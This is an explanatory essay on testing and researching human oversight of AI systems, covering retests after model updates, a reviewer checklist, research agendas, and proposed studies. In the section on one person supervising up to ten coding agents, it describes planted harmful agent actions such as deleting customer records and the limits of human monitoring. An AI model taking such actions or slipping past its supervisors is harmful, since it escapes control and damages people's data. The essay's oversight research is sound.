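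A software update can invalidate earlier test results. The problem predates AI. In February 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the US Air Force couldn't use hundreds of hours of prototype flights to assess the effectiveness of its T-7A training jet, because the design had changed so much. An AI developer can change a model far more often than a manufacturer can redesign an aircraft.

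An update can make the team perform worse even when it makes the machine more accurate, as Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in experiments published in 2019. People learn where a system tends to go wrong and check it there. If a new version makes fewer mistakes but in different places, people who rely on what they learned will check the wrong cases.

Suppose the old version is wrong on 50 of 1,000 test scans and the new one on only 30, but 20 of those 30 are scans that the old version got right. Radiologists used to the old version will then meet errors where they have learned not to expect any. The developer can count these new errors in minutes by running both versions on the same scans. They are also the best errors to plant in a retest, because they show whether people can adapt.

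A retrained model, a different confidence threshold or a new way of displaying flags calls for a full trial, because each can alter which errors occur or how people respond. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu doesn't. A change of use also calls for a full trial, even if the code stays the same. For example, software that a hospital tested on emergency patients may later be used to screen outpatients, among whom bleeds are much rarer.

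The hospital should decide before release which changes will trigger a retest, because it will be easy to find reasons to skip one later. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires programme managers to set such criteria and to monitor the system and its surroundings for changes. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, has recommended that the department's policies also require repeated testing and continuing input from users. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

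Releasing a system in stages limits the damage if the trial's results were wrong. Porter and colleagues compare this to training junior doctors. The system first does its least risky task under supervision and records what it would have done in riskier ones. Testers use those records to decide when to give it more freedom. The records work well for judging the machine, but they don't show how people would have responded to the riskier actions, so each new stage needs its own test with operators.

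### What a reviewer should ask to see

Whoever approves the system will probably not have watched the trial. They should ask for:

1. The pass criteria, with proof that the testers set them before they saw any results.
2. How the testers chose the operators, how much training they gave them, and which kinds of user they left out.
3. Results for the person alone, the machine alone and both together, on the same or closely matched cases.
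4. The number of machine errors in the test, where they came from and how often operators met one.
5. The share of errors caught, with a confidence interval that allows for differences between operators, and each operator's own result without their name.
6. Every wrongful override, and how many correct outputs the operators saw.
7. The number of operators who did not act in time, as well as the average time of those who did.
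8. Separate results for the most dangerous errors, even if there are too few for a reliable percentage.
9. The length of the sessions, and how long the operators had used the system before the test.
10. The exact version, settings and screen layout that the operators used, with a list of everything that has changed since.
11. The changes that will trigger a retest, and the name of the person who can suspend the system until it passes.

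## Choosing what research on human-machine interaction should study

A hospital can run its own trial to test whether its radiologists catch the errors of one version of one product. Finding out whether they will still catch those errors two years later, or how many AI agents one person can supervise, takes longer and larger studies than a single buyer will usually pay for, so funders have to decide which studies to support first.

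### Four published agendas

The longest list comes from the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which a committee wrote for part of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It contains 57 research objectives, divided into those for the next 5, 10 and 15 years. The committee expects a team to outperform both the person and the AI only if people can predict what the AI will do, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. But it calls all 57 objectives important and says that it is "not possible to fully prioritize them", so the list is little help to a funder who can pay for only three studies.

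The National Academies' 2025 report on machine learning starts from the reliability of the machine. It cites an image-recognition program that misclassifies 3 per cent of test pictures, which is 30 million times the one-in-a-billion failure rate that safety engineers commonly allow. The report identifies ten research gaps, such as better training data and better estimates of uncertainty, but none concerns how operators behave. Users appear mainly as something for engineers to model. One likely reason is that many safety-critical fields expect makers to show that a system is safe without human intervention. The committee considers leaving a doctor responsible for catching an AI's errors inconsistent with this approach.

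CSET's *Trusted Partners*, published in 2021, focuses on whether soldiers trust machines. In the US military's research budget for 2020, CSET found the word "trust" in only 18 of 789 components on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI. This count understates the research on trust, because other components covered related subjects such as reliability and transparency. CSET proposes seven directions for research, including how workload and uncertainty affect trust.

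*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the 2026 framework for human oversight, raises the possibility that useful oversight is sometimes unachievable, which the others mostly leave aside. It asks when people can reasonably be made responsible for oversight and what regulators or designers should do when they can't. It also warns that attackers may target the oversight arrangements. But its questions are broad, and each would need several studies.

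All four agendas call for more evidence about whole systems in real use. The 2025 report describes methods for this kind of evaluation as "largely a green field". The 2022 report illustrates why they matter with an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Emma Beede and colleagues, who studied the clinics, found that the AI rejected about a fifth of the nurses' photographs as too poor to grade, often because of bad lighting. These rejections were meant as a safety measure, but they could send a patient on an unnecessary trip to a distant hospital.

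The agendas differ on the person's role. The 2022 committee wants better human-machine teams in which the human has authority, while the 2025 committee wants components that rely less on people to step in when they fail. The 2025 report will be more useful to funders of fail-safes, and the other three to funders of operator studies.

Both longer agendas also contain too little about language models. The 2022 committee called for a new language to replace ordinary speech between people and AI, partly because computers still processed speech poorly. People now give agents instructions in plain English, but plain English is still ambiguous, which was the committee's other reason. The 2025 committee chose not to focus on chatbots.

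### Ranking the questions

A study is most useful when its result could change what people do. Take the scan software that is wrong on 1 per cent of scans, where radiologists' review is worthwhile only if they catch more than about 40 per cent of its errors. A study could measure how many they catch after a year of ordinary work. The hospital should keep the review if they catch 70 per cent and redesign it if they catch only 20 per cent. A study of whether radiologists like the software would probably not change that decision.

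Six candidate questions can be ranked in this way.

| Rank | Question | Decision the answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do people keep catching rare errors over months of real use? | Whether to count a person's review as a safeguard |
| 2 | How many agents can one person supervise? | How many people to employ, and whether to rely on them or on automatic limits |
| 3 | Do people keep the skills they need to check or replace the machine? | Whether to schedule regular work without it |
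| 4 | Do laboratory results hold in the field? | Whether a short, cheap trial is enough for approval |
| 5 | When do people rely too much on fluent language models? | How to present answers, and which tasks to allow |
| 6 | How do several people and several machines work together? | Who does what in large operations such as air defence |

This order is a judgement. Supervision of agents ranks above loss of skill because companies are already choosing how many agents to give each employee, and a mistake can do harm the same day. Skills fade more slowly, and people may be able to regain them. The question of whether laboratory results hold in the field would rank higher if it needed a separate study, but researchers can answer much of it by testing the same people in both settings.

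Fluent language models affect far more people than scan software does. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fluency trap", in which fluent language often increases trust without improving decisions. Trials have already shown that physicians follow wrong advice from ChatGPT, so another trial showing the same thing would change little. A trial that identified which kinds of wording mislead people could improve many products.

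A military funder might reasonably put larger teams first. The National Academies' 2022 report notes that most research on teams covers groups that work together in one place for hours, while military teams may be scattered and work together for weeks. Team studies are expensive because members of a team influence one another. An experiment with 20 teams of five involves 100 people but gives only 20 independent results.

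### A year of rare errors

To answer the top-ranked question, researchers could recruit 80 radiologists who already use scan software and tell them that test cases will appear in their lists, but not when. Over a year, each radiologist would get 12 old scans on which the software had made a real mistake. A radiologist who reads 400 head scans a month would see about five software errors a month instead of four.

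The same radiologists would also take a one-day test with one error in every 15 scans. The main outcome would be the share of errors they catch, and the study would compare the share on that day with the share in ordinary work. With 960 planted errors, the estimate for ordinary work would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, even after allowing for differences between radiologists. The study would have a good chance of detecting a 12-point fall between the first three months and the last three. Experts would review a sample of cases in which radiologists overruled the software, to count wrongful overrides.

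According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little research has compared how well people detect different patterns of AI errors. The study could therefore give half of the radiologists one planted error a month and the other half three in a single week each quarter. If the radiologists notice clustered errors but miss isolated ones, hospitals should concentrate their extra checks on isolated errors.

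If the catch rate was below 40 per cent at the end of the year, a hospital with the error rates in the example should stop counting the review as a safeguard until it had changed and retested the review. If the rate stayed close to the one-day result, regulators would have good reason to accept short trials of similar products.

### One person and ten agents

Researchers on robot control use the term fan-out for the maximum number of agents one person can keep busy. If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a person's time, one person can keep (20 + 4)/4 = 6 such agents busy. The number that person can safely supervise may be lower, because the formula leaves no time for noticing a harmful action that an agent hasn't asked about. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that supervising systems of many agents in real time may be infeasible. CSET describes a similar problem in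 army convoys, where replacing some crewed trucks with automated ones leaves the remaining soldiers with more to watch and decide.

A study could randomly assign 150 software developers to supervise one, three or ten coding agents for eight weeks. The agents would do real tasks on a copy of their company's code. Each agent would also attempt two planted harmful actions a week, such as deleting customer records, and the test software would block any that the developer allowed. The study could detect a difference of about 10 percentage points between groups in the share of harmful actions that developers stopped.

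The main outcome should be the number of harmful actions missed per completed task, because more agents make more mistakes as well as doing more work. Suppose each agent attempts two harmful actions a week, and people stop 50 per cent of them when they supervise one agent and 30 per cent when they supervise ten. They then miss one a week with one agent and 14 with ten, but misses per agent rise by only 40 per cent. A company might accept that increase if the actions are easy to undo and reject it if they aren't.

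If developers supervised three agents about as well as one but did much worse with ten, companies would have evidence for limiting how many agents each developer supervises. If developers stopped fewer than one in five harmful actions even with a single agent, companies should spend money on automatic limits and on making actions reversible before hiring more supervisors.

### Two years with and without practice

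The Polish colonoscopy study couldn't show that AI had made doctors less skilled, partly because the patients and other conditions may have changed. A study of skill retention can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same stored cases.

A study could recruit 180 radiologists at hospitals that are about to buy scan-reading software and assign them at random to three groups of 60. One group would use the software on every scan. Another would read one list a week unaided, with the software checking afterwards. The last would wait two years for the software, which is defensible while trial results conflict on whether it helps. Every six months, all three groups would read a new set of 120 stored scans, 40 of them with faint bleeds, without the software. The outcome would be the share of bleeds found, and the study could detect a difference between groups of about 5 percentage points in how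 much that share changed.

After two years, the radiologists would take the test twice, before and after a week of unaided work. If their results recovered, they had probably got into the habit of waiting for a flag. If not, a loss of skill would be more likely.

If the radiologists who always used the software got worse at reading scans without it, and those with a weekly unaided list didn't, hospitals should schedule unaided reading for everyone. If neither group got worse compared with the radiologists still waiting for the software, hospitals could drop the weekly lists and save the time. Trainees may never learn to read scans unaided, so they would need a separate study lasting at least as long as their training.

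### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some researchers think it is a mistake to model machines as teammates. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined computers as partners and Douglas Engelbart saw them as extensions of a person's own abilities. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sides with Engelbart and prefers the word "supertool". *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) collects essays on the question.

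The 2022 committee defends the team model because decades of research on teamwork can help designers work out what each member needs to know and when. It defines a team as members who depend on each other and have their own roles in reaching a shared goal. People and dogs can form good teams under this definition, so a teammate needn't be human or have equal authority. The committee also advises against giving AI human-like features, which it considers misleading.

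In an experiment that the National Academies describe, a program replaced one member of a three-person crew controlling a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The program could exchange messages in restricted English, but it didn't send the others the information they needed until they asked. Having to keep asking delayed their work on targets. They then began to behave like the program, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. Testing only whether the program answered questions correctly would have missed this fault.

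Shneiderman objects that the metaphor encourages people to expect human qualities that a machine lacks and obscures the responsibility of those who build and use it. A manager may feel less responsible for a "colleague's" mistake than for the output of a tool the manager chose. Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington similarly objects to the word "partner" in *Can AI Make the Team* (Communications of the ACM), because people have feelings to consider, while with a machine only the answers matter.

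The most direct evidence for the objectors comes from Emma Wiles, a business professor at Boston University. She found that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when they were told that the work came from an "AI employee" instead of a chatbot, according to *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026), an article shared by ISPR, a society that studies how people experience technology.

Other studies find benefits in the teammate role, but mostly in how people feel and communicate. Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta found that presenting a language model as a teammate improved how people perceived it and interacted with it. In *Cracking the Case Together* (2026), people who saw the AI as a teammate while solving a mystery felt more cohesion and had more collaborative conversations. The study suggests that this need not harm performance. But people may have seen the AI as a teammate because the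 conversation was already going well. Cohesion could also make them less willing to challenge a wrong answer.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate how designers plan shared work from what users are told. A company can use research on teamwork to decide when its software should provide information without being asked, and still describe it to users as software. That is the safer choice on present evidence, although this judgment depends heavily on one result about labels.

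Changing an AI's label may not change how people see it. According to *Emerging Scholars' Showcase*, seeing an AI as a teammate goes along with behaviour such as taking the initiative and building a relationship, so a chatty "tool" that offers unprompted suggestions may still seem like a colleague. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes the word "sidekick" and reports that it produced new design ideas in fields such as aircraft maintenance and missile defence. This doesn't show that operators will catch more errors, though.

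An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly varying both the label and the behaviour. Some people would use an AI called a tool, and others would use one called a teammate. Within each group, the AI would volunteer information to half the people and only answer questions from the rest. Planted errors would show whether the label, the behaviour or the combination made people less careful.

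### What has slowed the field, and what might help

Small samples leave many results uncertain, including the heart-sound experiment's finding on experience. Several hospitals can run the same study and combine their data, but they have to agree on the measures beforehand.

Many studies also use a simulated AI, because researchers need it to make mistakes at chosen moments, but these invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Some researchers now use a real product's own errors, as in the study of knee scans, or insert errors into a working product, as Anthropic did with its coding agent. The 2022 report also recommends dedicated test facilities and tests at the limits of what the AI can do, where a person's help matters most.

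When a study measures trust instead of performance, its result can be impossible to interpret. CSET lists questionnaires, brain activity and facial expressions among the ways researchers measure trust. It also describes a study of a robotic mule in a simulated infantry squad, where people trusted the robot less when it made errors, even if it displayed information about its plans and reasoning. People may have been right to trust it less, but it's impossible to tell from a trust score alone.

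AI systems also change before long studies finish. The 2025 report describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, and a two-year study started today would probably outlast several versions of its software. Researchers can keep one version throughout, but patients and staff would miss any improvements. They can also study features that will still be relevant in later versions, such as how often errors occur and whether the person answers first. If researchers save every output, a later team can repeat the test on the same cases with a newer model.

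Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid treatments added and dropped drugs while it was running, so researchers didn't have to set up a new trial for each one. A standing trial of human oversight could replace software versions in the same way, as long as it compared people who used the same version at the same time. Vaccaro and colleagues' automated review can add new studies as they appear, but not measurements that the original researchers never took.

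Money and expertise remain obstacles. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a workshop report, argues that safety research is a good use of public funds because it is hard to profit from and companies therefore give it a lower priority. The 2022 committee wants computer scientists to work with human-factors engineers, social scientists and systems engineers. Companies also control the products and usage records that field studies need, and they have a stake in the results. A public funder can ask them for access, pay independent researchers to run the study and require a contract that lets the researchers publish whatever they find.
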